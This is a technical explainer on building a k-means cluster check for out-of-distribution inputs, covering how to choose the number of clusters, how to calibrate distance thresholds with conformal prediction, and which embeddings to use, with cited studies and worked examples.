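In *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, Schubert (2022) argues that people should abandon the method. One of his objections is that the plot's two axes measure unrelated things, so the angle between parts of the curve has no meaning, and stretching an axis can move the apparent elbow. He also tested eight published formulas for finding the elbow automatically. They all worked on data with three well-separated groups, but on evenly spread data, where the right answer is a single cluster, they mostly chose four to six. On a dataset with 25 groups, some overlapping, their answers ranged from 3 to 38.

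These are small tests on artificial data, but they are enough to show that an elbow can't be taken as evidence of groups. Schubert's own baseline for structureless data needs a correction, however. He divides a one-dimensional dataset into k equal slices and concludes that W should fall as 1/k. This adds up the variances of the slices without allowing for each slice having only 1/k of the points. With that allowance, W falls as 1/k² in one dimension, in line with the formula above. His baseline of 1/k is right for two dimensions, but it would be badly wrong for embeddings, whose W may fall much more slowly even if they contain real groups. (He does mention the version that depends on d as an alternative.)

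*Ultrametric Cluster Hierarchies* (2025) partly defends the elbow method, calling it "surprisingly viable" for ultrametric distances, which are defined by where two points' branches join in a tree. For these distances, an algorithm can find the best clusterings for every k at once, so poor runs can't distort the curve, and the curve always gets flatter as k increases. These guarantees don't apply to ordinary k-means, which uses Euclidean distances, and they don't answer Schubert's objection that structureless data can produce a bend.

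### Other rules for finding groups

**Kneedle** is one of the automatic elbow-finders that Schubert tested. It smooths the curve, rescales both axes to run from 0 to 1, and looks for the point furthest from the diagonal that joins the two ends. This makes the answer depend on the largest k the developer tries, K. If W falls as 1/k, the curve's distance below the diagonal is

(K − k)(k − 1) / (k(K − 1))

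which is largest at k = √K. So on evenly spread two-dimensional data, the basic method will find an elbow at 5 if the developer tries up to 25 clusters, and at 10 if the developer tries up to 100. Schubert's results fit this pattern. Kneedle chose 5 on his evenly spread data when K was 25. On the dataset with 25 groups, it chose 8 when K was 50 and 10 when K was 100.

**The silhouette** measures how much closer each point is to its own cluster than to the next one. Let a be the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

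s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A point's silhouette score is close to 1 if it is deep inside a well-separated cluster, near 0 if it is on a border, and negative if it is closer to another cluster. The developer chooses the k with the highest average score. With two clusters in the ten-point example, (1,1) scores 0.90, and (8,8), the corner of group B nearest group A, scores 0.38. The average over all ten points is 0.72 with two clusters and 0.49 with three. This method can never give k = 1, because the score is undefined without a second cluster. On Schubert's evenly spread data, it gave k = 4.

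**The gap statistic** compares the data with simulated data that have no groups. Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced it to replace the visual judgement with an explicit baseline. The developer generates random datasets, for example by spreading points evenly over the range of each feature, and clusters them in the same way as the real data. Write W* for their within-cluster sum of squares. The gap is the average of log W* minus log W:

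Gap(k) = E[log W*(k)] − log W(k)

A large gap means the real data form tighter clusters than structureless data would. The original rule is to choose the smallest k whose gap is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for random error in the simulations. Unlike the silhouette, this rule can give a single cluster.

Schubert recommends the gap statistic, the variance ratio criterion, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, and the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra clusters. But such rules often disagree. In Pérez-Reche's example of 200 points from three groups, two of them close together, the silhouette gave two clusters, the variance ratio criterion nine, and the gap statistic one. Over 100 such datasets, the gap statistic found the three groups 81 times, the variance ratio criterion 70 times and the silhouette 64 times. With five well-separated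 groups in 20 dimensions, each of the three rules was right at least 98 times.

The gap statistic also did well on Pérez-Reche's evenly spread data, choosing one cluster for 99 of 100 two-dimensional datasets. Schubert had found that it failed on such data, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. Schubert used k-means on a single dataset and noted that some of the gap results changed with the random seed, while Pérez-Reche used a hierarchical algorithm.

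The result of a test for clusters can also depend on how data with no groups are simulated. Pérez-Reche's significance test for elbows compares the sharpness of each bend with simulated data of this kind. Applied to k-means on 100 datasets with three groups, the test gave evidence for three clusters in 99. It also gave evidence for two clusters in 38 datasets when the simulated points filled a box aligned with the features, but in only two when the box followed the main directions of the data. He argues that a dataset can have meaningful structure at several scales, so looking for a single best k may be a mistake.

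### A coverage check needs a resolution

All these rules estimate the number of natural groups, but a coverage check only needs clusters that fit the training data closely enough to exclude empty space. For this purpose, k sets how finely the clusters describe the data.

Thorndike's address mentions a dress designer who has to decide how many sizes to make. The designer can pick a number by weighing a closer fit against the cost of stocking more sizes, even if women don't fall into natural groups by size. Thorndike also says that someone can fix the number of clusters "by administrative fiat" on practical grounds, then look for the most compact way to form that many clusters.

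The number of clusters needed to cover the training data closely can be very different from the number of natural groups. A ring of training data is a single group, but covering it without the empty middle may take a dozen clusters. Schubert's dataset with 25 groups shows that there can be several reasonable answers even when the groups are real. Going from seven clusters to eight brought the biggest improvement, the silhouette score was highest at 21 because that number kept touching groups together, and 25 gave the finest division. A coverage check might work well with any of these, depending on how much empty space the larger clusters enclose and whether OOD inputs ever fall there.

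Too few clusters cause misses because they enclose gaps between groups, as the single cluster did in the ten-point example. More clusters can exclude these gaps, but the number needed to shrink the radii everywhere grows quickly with the dimension d. If the data are evenly spread, the radius of each of k clusters is proportional to k^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many clusters, which is four times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. If the data really vary in many directions, no practical number of clusters will follow their outline closely. Extra clusters then help mainly by separating groups with large gaps between them.

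### What goes wrong with too many clusters

Too many clusters cause false alarms, because each cluster has too few points to give a reliable radius. K-means minimises squared distances, so it tends to put extra clusters where the data is most scattered, and the false alarms start there. The best grouping of the ten points into six clusters leaves group A whole and gives each of the five points in group B its own cluster. Those five clusters have a radius of zero, so the check will flag every new input from group B's part of the space unless it is an exact copy of a training point.

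Clusters with several members can still have radii that are too small, because the centroid is the mean of those same members and so lies closer to them than to new points. Suppose a group's points lie at an average squared distance v from the group's true centre. If a cluster contains m randomly chosen points from this group, the average squared distance from its centroid is

- v(1 − 1/m) for its own members
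- v(1 + 1/m) for new points from the same group.

With five members, the average squared distance from the centre is 1.5 times as large for new points as for members, but with 100 members it is only 1.02 times as large. The difference matters most in high dimensions. If a group varies equally in all 384 directions and its points are normally distributed, their squared distances from the centre typically differ from the average by only about 7%. A radius taken from five members would then exclude nearly every new point.

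Even k = 3 can make decisions unstable. In the ten-point example, there are four equally good ways to form three clusters, all with the same W. Each splits group B into two corners along one side of the square and the remaining three points. The check passes the input (14.5, 11), just to the right of the square, if the pair is on the left or right side, but flags it if the pair is at the top or bottom.

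When k = n, every training point is its own centroid and all the radii are zero, so the check rejects everything new. Developers can avoid this by using a single threshold, based on the distances from in-distribution examples held out from k-means to their nearest centroids. The check is then a nearest-neighbour detector, since every centroid is a training point. This can work well, but the detector has to store the whole training set.

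### Choosing k by testing the check

Since the clusters are meant to detect OOD inputs, developers can choose k by building the check with several values and comparing how many mistakes it makes with each. Doubling k each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) covers a wide range with few trials.

Held-out data can show when k is too large. If each radius is the 95th percentile of the training distances, the check should flag roughly 5% of held-out inputs. If it flags 5% with 20 clusters but 15% with 200, many of the 200 clusters probably have too few points. Larger clusters, a minimum radius or a threshold set on held-out data can reduce false alarms.

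False alarms alone can't show when k is too small, because a single huge cluster will accept almost all the held-out data as well as a lot of empty space. To measure misses without waiting for real OOD inputs, developers can deliberately withhold part of the training data:

1. Choose a group that people can identify, such as one product, one hospital or one type of request. Remove it from both the training data and the held-out data.
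2. For each k, build the check from the remaining data and adjust its threshold to flag the same share of held-out inputs, for example 5%.
3. Run the check on the withheld group and record what share it flags.
4. Put the group back, repeat the test with other groups, and average the results.

The false-alarm rate needs to be the same for every k, or a larger k may seem better just because it flags more of everything. Suppose the check detects 60% of withheld inputs with 5 clusters, 85% with 50 and 86% with 500. If there are only 200 withheld inputs, the last difference is well within random error, so 50 clusters would be sensible. Each cluster would also have, on average, ten times as many training points as with 500.

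The test can make detection look easier than it will be for new kinds of input if the network that produces the embeddings was trained on the withheld group, because the network may have learned to set that group apart. Retraining the network without the group avoids this but takes more work. The withheld groups may also be more similar to the remaining data than future OOD inputs will be, or less similar. A group used to choose k can't give an unbiased estimate of how well the finished check works, so developers should keep other groups for a final test.

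### What studies have found

Experiments with image networks suggest that the best k depends on the embedding as well as the data. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) trained networks without class labels by teaching them to match altered copies of the same image. They grouped the embeddings with k-means and scored each input by its distance to the nearest cluster. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales each direction by how much the data vary along it.

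They tried different numbers of clusters with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, as the OOD data. They took embeddings from the end of each of the network's four blocks of layers. As they added clusters, the AUROC rose for the first three blocks but fell for the last. The last block gave the best detection overall, so they used a single cluster in their other experiments, even though CIFAR-10 has ten classes. More clusters did help, however, for networks trained with class labels.

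The simple check with spheres may still need more than one cluster, because a sphere can't stretch to fit elongated data as a single Mahalanobis cluster can. Extra clusters are also harder to fit with Mahalanobis distance, because each needs its own estimate of how the features vary together, from a smaller share of the data. This may partly explain why a single cluster did best, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. Developers should choose k again if they change the network, its training or the layer from which they take the embedding.

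In *Task Agnostic and Post-hoc Unseen Distribution Detection*, Dua, Yang and colleagues (2022) also found that the best number of clusters varied between tasks and datasets. In one experiment, they trained on a single CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated the other nine as anomalies. The average AUROC was 62.7% to 62.9% with one, two or three clusters, and 60.3% with four. But the effect depended on the training class. Going from one cluster to four raised the AUROC from 52.3% to 56.6% when the training images were cats, and lowered it from 64.0% to 54.8% when they were ships.

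TAPUDD avoids choosing a single number of clusters by combining the scores from 12 models, which have 1 to 10, 16 and 32 clusters. Each model is a Gaussian mixture, which allows elongated clusters, and uses Mahalanobis distance. The simplest version averages the scores. Others discard the most extreme scores or follow the majority of the models.

On hand X-rays with altered brightness, TAPUDD's combined score had an average AUROC of 82.0% for a network that predicts the patient's sex, compared with 81.7% for eight clusters alone. For a network that predicts age, the averages were 84.3% and 84.2%. The main benefit of combining was therefore that nobody had to find out in advance that eight was a good choice. Combining did not guarantee good detection. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, TAPUDD had an average AUROC of 76.3% over four OOD datasets, compared with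 79.3% for plain softmax confidence.

Developers could use the same idea with k-means by averaging an input's normalised distances over several values of k. In the ten-point example, the input (6,6) has a normalised distance of 0 with one cluster, 1.67 with two and about 1.8 with three. The input would pass if the check averaged the first two distances, which gives 0.83, but would be flagged if it averaged all three, which gives about 1.2. With only a few values of k, one bad clustering can still determine the result. Leaving out k = 1 is safer if the data may contain separate groups.

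## Where should the distance threshold lie?

The threshold determines how far an input can be from the clusters before the check flags it. Developers usually set it using only in-distribution inputs, at a chosen percentile of their distances to the clusters. If 95% of these inputs fall below the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 5%. The miss rate depends on where the OOD inputs lie, so it can't be estimated from in-distribution inputs alone.

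### Similar false alarms, very different misses

Experiments in *VERITAS* (Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury, 2025) show how much the miss rate can vary. They use a neural network receiver for 5G signals, which can fail when radio conditions differ from those in its training data. A monitor turns reference signals into a point with 256 coordinates. Each class of training conditions has a centroid and a radius that contains 95% of the class's training points.

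For each new input, the monitor finds the K nearest training points. The input passes if, for at least one of these neighbours, it lies within the radius of the neighbour's cluster and is no further from the centre than the neighbour is. With K = 15, the results were:

| What changed | False alarms | OOD signals caught |
|---|---|---|
| Type of radio channel | 5% | over 97% |
| Speed of the transmitter | 3–4% | over 98% |
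| Delay spread, to 400 nanoseconds | 4–6% | 60% |
| Delay spread, to 200 nanoseconds | 4–6% | 38% |

Delay spread measures how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive. The training data had delay spreads of 10 to 80 nanoseconds, and signals at 200 nanoseconds were similar enough to it that the monitor missed most of them. The radius followed the same 95% rule in every row, so nobody could have predicted these miss rates from it.

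With K = 5, an input has fewer chances to pass. The monitor then caught 61% of the signals at 200 nanoseconds, but it also flagged about 20% of normal signals in that experiment. So a 95% radius doesn't guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate if the check has other conditions.

Soltani and colleagues also varied the share of training points inside the radius from 50% to 100%. Detection of new channel types, which were far from the clusters, did not change, but detection of new delay spreads fell steadily as the radius grew. The threshold matters most when OOD inputs are close to the training data.

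Developers who have some OOD examples can use them to limit misses. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) build a region of acceptable inputs around individual training points. They set its threshold on held-out normal data, and shrink the region wherever it comes too close to known OOD examples until it excludes all of them. Developers could shrink a cluster's radius in the same way. This protects only against OOD inputs similar to the known ones, and the smaller radius may cause more false alarms.

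### The maximum, a percentile or standard deviations

The most lenient common rule sets each cluster's radius to the distance from its center to its furthest training point. Hayashi and Fujita (2020) chose this rule in *Cluster-based Zero-shot learning for multivariate data* so that the check would accept all the training data. They tested it on six two-class tabular datasets. They ran k-means on half of one class, then measured how often the check flagged points from the other half and how often it accepted points from the second class.

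A check that accepts every training point still wrongly flagged between 5% and 82% of the held-out examples from the class it was built on. The table gives the results for four of the datasets, ordered by the average number of training points per cluster.

| Dataset and training class | Training points per cluster | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, class 1 | 69 | 5% | 3% |
| Banana, class 2 | 11 | 21% | 21% |
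| Magic, class 1 | 9 | 26% | 27% |
| Banana, class 1 | 8 | 25% | 25% |
| Phoneme, class 1 | 7 | 28% | 26% |
| Phoneme, class 2 | 6 | 32% | 30% |
| Magic, class 2 | 4 | 54% | 54% |
| Ring, class 2 | 2 | 82% | 89% |

Small clusters aren't the only cause. Hayashi and Fujita chose the number of clusters that made the two error rates about equal, which required labels that developers normally don't have. Balancing the error rates took hundreds of clusters when the classes were hard to separate, as in the ring dataset, where class 2 surrounds class 1. But within each dataset, adding clusters also increased false alarms.

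The maximum is also more sensitive to stray points than a percentile. In *K-Means Based TinyML Anomaly Detection and Distributed Model Reuse*, Albaiz and Amsaad (2026) used a microcontroller to monitor the power consumption of a small fridge. They took the 95th percentile of the training distances and multiplied it by an adjustable factor to set the threshold. This is a convenient way to reduce false alarms, but the resulting threshold is no longer the 95th percentile.

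Other developers measure how many standard deviations a distance is from the mean distance, as *MAD-OOD* (2025) does to detect new kinds of malware. The share of in-distribution inputs that a given threshold flags then depends on the shape of the distribution. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean flags 0.13% of them if distances are normally distributed, 1.8% if they are exponentially distributed, and 10% in the worst case. Distances can't be negative and often have a long upper tail, so a normal distribution may fit them poorly. A percentile gives the intended rate without assuming a shape, so it is usually the better choice if there are enough data to estimate it.

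### Why training distances are too small

A percentile of the training distances still gives too small a radius, because each centroid lies closer to its own members than to new points. The mean of m random points misses the true centre of their group by an average squared distance of v/m, where v is the points' own average squared distance from that centre. This error adds v/m to the average for new points and takes the same amount off the average for members. New points are therefore further away, in squared distance, by a factor of

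(m + 1)/(m − 1)

In the ten-point example, the five members of group A have an average squared distance of 1.6 from their centroid. If these members were random draws, new points from the group would average 1.5 times as much, or 2.4. The squared radius is 2, so a new point with that average squared distance would be outside the circle.

Developers could enlarge the radius by this factor, but the formula assumes that the members of the cluster are fixed in advance. K-means also groups the points to make their distances small, so the true gap can be larger.

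The maximum rule would cause false alarms in small clusters even if the centroid didn't depend on the members. If a new point comes from the same group as a cluster's m members, each of the m + 1 points is equally likely to be the furthest from a fixed centre, so the new point falls outside the radius with probability 1/(m + 1). For four members, that is 20%. The observed rate for clusters of about four points in the magic dataset was 54%, which suggests that fitting the centroids to the training points added many more false alarms.

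### A threshold with a guarantee

The same argument about ranks leads to a better rule, as long as the points used to set the threshold are not the ones used to form the clusters. The rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that provide guarantees without assuming a particular distribution. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes how to use it to detect outliers. For the clustering check, the steps are:

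1. Fit the clusters and any radii on the training data, then leave them unchanged.
2. Calculate the check's score for each of n held-out in-distribution inputs, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, α.
4. Use the score in position j as the threshold, where j = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Flag any new input that scores above the threshold.

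The guarantee requires the n held-out scores and the new score to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The check flags it only if it comes after position j, and the probability of that is

(n + 1 − j)/(n + 1) ≤ α

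With 99 held-out inputs and α = 5%, j is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new normal input scores above it with probability 5 in 100. Ties between scores can only lower this probability.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few held-out inputs. With 20 of them, an ordinary 95th percentile could be the 19th smallest score, which a new normal input exceeds with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The conformal rule uses the 20th smallest score, which lowers this probability to 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a detector of robot failures, uses the percentile without this correction and so describes its false-alarm rate as approximate.

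If j is larger than n, there is too little data, and only a check that accepts every input would satisfy the guarantee. The smallest n that avoids this is 19 for a rate of 5% and 99 for a rate of 1%.

Some papers give each input a p-value instead of comparing its score with a threshold:

p = (1 + number of held-out scores at least as large as the input's) / (n + 1)

The check flags the input if p is at most the limit α. If 3 of 99 held-out inputs score at least as high as the new one, p is 0.04, so the check flags it at a limit of 5% but not at 1%. The p-value is more useful if people want to rank the flags or change the limit later.

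A conformal threshold doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the check misses. If the check scored inputs at random, the threshold would still keep false alarms to 5%, but the check would miss about 95% of OOD inputs.

### How much one held-out set can mislead

The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets that the developers might have collected. They have only one, and the false-alarm rate they get with it may be higher or lower. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the realised rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

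realised rate ~ Beta(n + 1 − j, j)

For 99 held-out inputs and α = 5%, the realised rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution. Its standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points, and the rate has a 9% chance of exceeding 8%. With 999 held-out inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked this result on photographs of house numbers. They made 53 sets of 10,000 from more than 530,000 extra images. They used each set in turn to calibrate a detector to a rate of 10%, then measured the realised rate on all the other images. The 53 rates varied around 10%, and their spread closely matched the Beta distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points for sets of this size.

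Developers who need more certainty about the false-alarm rate they get from their own held-out set can choose a stricter target. With 99 held-out scores, they could set the threshold at the 98th smallest instead of the 95th. The average false-alarm rate is then 2%, and there is a 96% chance that the realised rate is no higher than 5%. This raises the threshold, which can increase misses but not reduce them. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops guarantees of this stronger kind that hold for all thresholds at once, so developers can look at the scores before choosing one.

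### What breaks the guarantee

The rule fails if the held-out scores aren't exchangeable with the scores of future normal inputs. Changing the detector after calibrating it can cause this, as can using the held-out data to choose the number of clusters. For this reason, *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), which trains image networks with artificial outliers, uses a rough threshold during training and a separate conformal calibration after the network is fixed. Only the final calibration comes with a guarantee.

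Recordings from sensors cause a more common problem. Ten minutes of video at 30 frames a second contain 18,000 frames, but they may all show one street on one sunny afternoon. Using n = 18,000 in the formula would greatly overstate how much the developers know about normal driving. Splitting these frames at random between the training and held-out sets is even worse, because nearly every held-out frame will then have an almost identical neighbour in the training data. The held-out distances will then be too small, like the training distances. Holding out whole drives, days or machines avoids this.

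Albaiz and Amsaad took both the clusters and the threshold from the first 20% of a 14-day recording of one fridge. This portion contains 8,600 measurements but covers only about three days of use. If the fridge behaves differently in a warm week, its normal measurements may fall beyond the threshold.

For robots, the natural unit for counting false alarms is often a whole attempt at a task. Suppose a check has a 1% false-alarm rate on each frame and an attempt lasts 300 frames. If the frames were independent, the check would raise at least one false alarm in 95% of normal attempts. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real figure will be lower, but the 1% rate alone is not enough to calculate it. For robots that act on camera images and written instructions, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) records the highest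 score in each successful attempt and applies the conformal rule to these maxima. The limit α then applies to whole successful attempts, however closely related their frames are.

Normal inputs also change over time, for instance as sensors age. Developers may want to update the threshold with recent inputs, but unlabelled inputs may include OOD ones. Suppose 20% of recent inputs are OOD and score higher than all the normal ones. If the system updates its threshold to the 95th percentile of this mixture, it will flag only the highest-scoring quarter of the OOD inputs. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that developers can't distinguish a change in normal inputs from this kind of contamination using unlabelled data alone. People therefore need to inspect at least some of the recent inputs before using them to update the threshold.

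Combining detectors can raise the false-alarm rate above the rate each one was calibrated to. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) describes a filter that accepts an input only if it passes three detectors, each calibrated to a false-alarm rate of 5%. The filter's false-alarm rate can reach 15% if the detectors raise false alarms on different inputs. To keep it at 5%, developers can calibrate each detector to 1.67%, or combine the three scores into one and calibrate that.

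### One threshold or one for each cluster

An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between clusters. Suppose 10% of normal inputs belong to a widely scattered cluster and the rest to compact ones. A global threshold at the 95th percentile of distance could flag half of the scattered cluster and nothing else. The overall rate would be 5%, as intended, but if the scattered cluster represents a rare type of patient, the system would send half of those patients' inputs to a person or a fallback.

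Separate thresholds can give each cluster the same false-alarm rate, but they require much more data. To guarantee a rate of 1% within a cluster, developers need at least 99 held-out inputs from that cluster. For 50 clusters, they need at least 4,950 inputs even if the inputs are spread evenly, and rare clusters will usually have too few.

A useful compromise is to take a radius for each cluster from the training data, then calibrate a single threshold for the normalised distance. With 999 held-out inputs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest normalised distance. If that is 1.18, the check accepts inputs up to 1.18 radii from a centroid. The radii adjust for the different sizes of the clusters, and the calibration corrects for radii that are generally too small, but it guarantees only the overall false-alarm rate, so the rates for individual clusters may still differ.

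*CADeSH* (Meidan, Avraham et al., 2023) proposed a separate threshold for each cluster in a system that looks for cyber-attacks in the network traffic of smart-home devices. A neural network first sets aside common traffic, and k-means then sorts the rarer normal traffic into 15 clusters. Each cluster's threshold is a high percentile, such as the 95th or 99th, of the distances in a separate validation set, so the thresholds don't depend on the points that formed the clusters. The training set covered 13 days of traffic and the validation set covered three.

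The results they report, however, use one cutoff for all the clusters, so the separate thresholds remain untested. They converted each distance to a number between 0 and 1 and picked 0.75 because it separated attacks from normal traffic well in the test data. They also used the test data to choose the system's other settings, so the reported performance is likely to be better than a new user would get.

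Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, compared the two approaches directly. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 in three ways:

- ordinary training to predict the class labels
- supervised contrastive training, which pulls images with the same label together in the embedding space
- SimCLR, which uses no labels and pulls together altered copies of the same image.

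They formed clusters from the class labels, with k-means, or with Gaussian mixtures, and also tried a single cluster. They measured distances with the Mahalanobis distance or cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. The OOD images showed house numbers or came from the CIFAR collection they hadn't used for training.

The clusters differed in size. In the network with supervised contrastive training, the radius that contained 95% of a cluster's training images was almost 2.5 times as large for the largest cluster as for the smallest, for both the class clusters and the k-means clusters. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues therefore expected separate thresholds to work better.

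The comparison between separate thresholds for each cluster and one global threshold used a probability score calculated from each input's distance. The score depended on where that distance ranked among the distances in the input's cluster for separate thresholds, or among those in all clusters together for the global threshold. The global threshold had a slightly higher AUROC in most cases. The suggested explanation is that the clusters overlapped so much that their different sizes hardly mattered.

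Another possible explanation is that the separate scores were less precise. Each relied on the images in only one cluster, and any input further away than all of them gets the same extreme score, however far away it is. The study didn't test dividing the distance by the cluster's radius, which doesn't have this limit. AUROC measures how well scores rank inputs over all thresholds, so the result doesn't show whether one cutoff gives every cluster an acceptable false-alarm rate.

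The other choices interacted in ways that would be hard to predict. SimCLR worked best with a single cluster and Mahalanobis distance. Ordinary training with cosine similarity did best when CIFAR-100 was the training data. A smaller network had lower AUROCs overall, and SimCLR did better on it than the methods that use labels. The study concludes that there is "no clear winner and not even a solid trend, yet". It makes sense to start with whichever version is easier to calibrate, measure the false-alarm rate in each cluster, and add separate thresholds if the rates differ too much.

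### Choosing the false-alarm rate

Developers can calibrate a threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate, but they still have to choose the rate. They can try several percentiles on a test set that includes OOD inputs. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues, 2025) does this for image embeddings from SimCLR, using the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. It reports accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. The last column shows the expected accuracy if half the test images were OOD and the detector caught all of them.

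| Percentile used as threshold | Reported accuracy | Expected with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | 90% | 90% |
| 85th | 92% | 92.5% |
| 90th | 95% | 95% |
| 95th | 97% | 97.5% |
| 99th | 91% | 99.5% |

The first four results match the expected values almost exactly, so the rise from 90% to 97% probably reflects only the falling number of false alarms. A higher percentile permits a larger distance and leads to fewer rejections, so Salhab and colleagues are wrong to attribute the drop at the 99th percentile to the detector becoming too strict and rejecting valid images. If the figure is correct, the drop must come from misses, and about 17% of OOD images would have to lie between the last two thresholds and be accepted only at the higher one. Separate miss rates would have shown whether this happened.

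The best percentile in such a test also depends on how many of the test inputs are OOD. If only 1% were OOD, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 95.1% at the 95th percentile and 98.8% at the 99th, which would reverse the ranking. A check that never flagged anything would be even more accurate, at 99%. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to choose the threshold when OOD inputs are rare.

Counting correct and false flags is more informative than looking at the detection and false-alarm rates alone. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a check that catches 70% of them and falsely flags 1% of the rest raises 70 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only 41% of its flags are correct.

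Meidan and colleagues' results look much better because attacks made up 17.5% of their test data. The system caught 4,735 of 4,783 malicious traffic records and flagged 315 of 22,472 normal ones, so 94% of its flags were correct. If only one record in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than 7% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

Whether a lower threshold is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose allowing a false-alarm rate of 5% in the example with 10,000 inputs would raise detection from 70% to 85%. The check would catch 15 more OOD inputs and raise 396 more false alarms, or about 26 for each extra catch. The lower threshold is worthwhile if a miss does more than 26 times as much harm as a false alarm. That might well be true of a missed tumour, but not of a mislabelled holiday photo. Reviewers would also have to check 580 flagged inputs instead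 of 169. If they can't keep up, they may start approving flagged inputs without looking properly, and the extra detections will be lost.

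## What should be measured, and with which distance?

The clustering check can only detect differences that its representation preserves. If a network converts photographs to greyscale, a red tomato and a green one may get the same embedding, and changing the number of clusters, the threshold or the distance formula will not separate them. Developers therefore have to decide what to measure before choosing a distance formula.

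### Choosing a representation

Raw features work well when there are few of them and each has a clear meaning, as with the pump's temperature and vibration. With raw features, a person can also find out which reading caused a flag. Photographs need an embedding instead of raw pixels.

Using a hidden layer of the task model takes almost no extra compute, since the model already computes its activations. These activations emphasise the differences that affect the model's answers, but may leave out others.

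An autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to compress each input into a short code and then rebuild the input from it. The code tends to keep the information that helps most with rebuilding, which may describe a large plain background rather than a small tumour.

General-purpose encoders are trained on a wide range of data. DINOv2, for example, is an image encoder trained without labels on many kinds of photographs. These encoders separate broad kinds of input well but can miss distinctions that matter only in one specialised field.

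### What a classifier leaves out

A classifier may discard the information that would show an input is new. A network trained to tell types of tissue apart in microscope images doesn't need to record that they are microscope images, because all its training images are. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a network that keeps only the information it needs to predict the classes will keep none about the domain that all its training images share.

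Real networks compress their inputs less completely, but they can come close. In a follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), the group trained a network on six classes of colon tissue. Its embeddings had 2,048 coordinates but in effect varied along only about five directions.

The follow-up also compared networks trained on a narrow task with a frozen copy of DINOv2, which had no training on the task. The detector used the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of each class. The table shows the average share, over eight datasets, of normal images the detector would wrongly flag at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images.

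| Embedding | OOD images from other domains | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on the task | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| DINOv2, trained on the task | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.1% | 81.2% |

The frozen encoder is excellent at spotting a satellite photo among tissue images, but poor at spotting an unfamiliar type of tissue. Training it on the task removes most of the first ability and improves the second only slightly. No embedding in the table detects new classes well enough for practical use, since guessing would give 95%.

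Developers can combine two embeddings to get more of the benefits of each. *Domain Feature Collapse* first checks each image with frozen DINOv2, then checks the images that pass with the task network's embedding. With nearest-neighbour checks and a ResNet-50, this reduced the average FPR95 for images from other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%, and barely changed the rate for images of new classes. The first check did much worse on a dataset of rock photographs, because the training set contained oddities such as a marble countertop that made the 99th-percentile threshold very high. Using the 98th percentile reduced the FPR95 on that dataset from 52.5% to 27.9%.

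### Averaging the words of a text

Language models usually produce an embedding for each token (a word or part of a word). The clustering check needs a single point for each input, so developers often average the token embeddings, which is called mean pooling.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which averaging hides the difference between normal and OOD texts. Each text has two tokens with two coordinates each. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text has an average close to (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate the two groups.

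Averaging also dilutes a local anomaly. If one token in a 100-token text lies 10 units from its usual position, the average moves by only 0.1 units.

AP-OOD uses weighted averages instead. It learns a set of vectors from normal texts and gives each token a weight that depends on how well it matches a vector w:

weight of token z = exp(β w·z) / (sum of exp(β w·z′) over all tokens z′ in the text)

Here w·z is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If β is zero, the result is the ordinary average over all tokens. With a larger β, the best-matching tokens dominate the average. The method then compares each weighted average with the corresponding one for the training data.

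Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a model that summarises BBC news articles. With a threshold that accepted 95% of BBC articles, the Mahalanobis distance between averages also accepted 92% of articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, while AP-OOD accepted 13%. For an English–French translation model, AP-OOD reduced the mean share of OOD inputs accepted across eight datasets only from 80% to 75%, so averaging was evidently not the main obstacle there.

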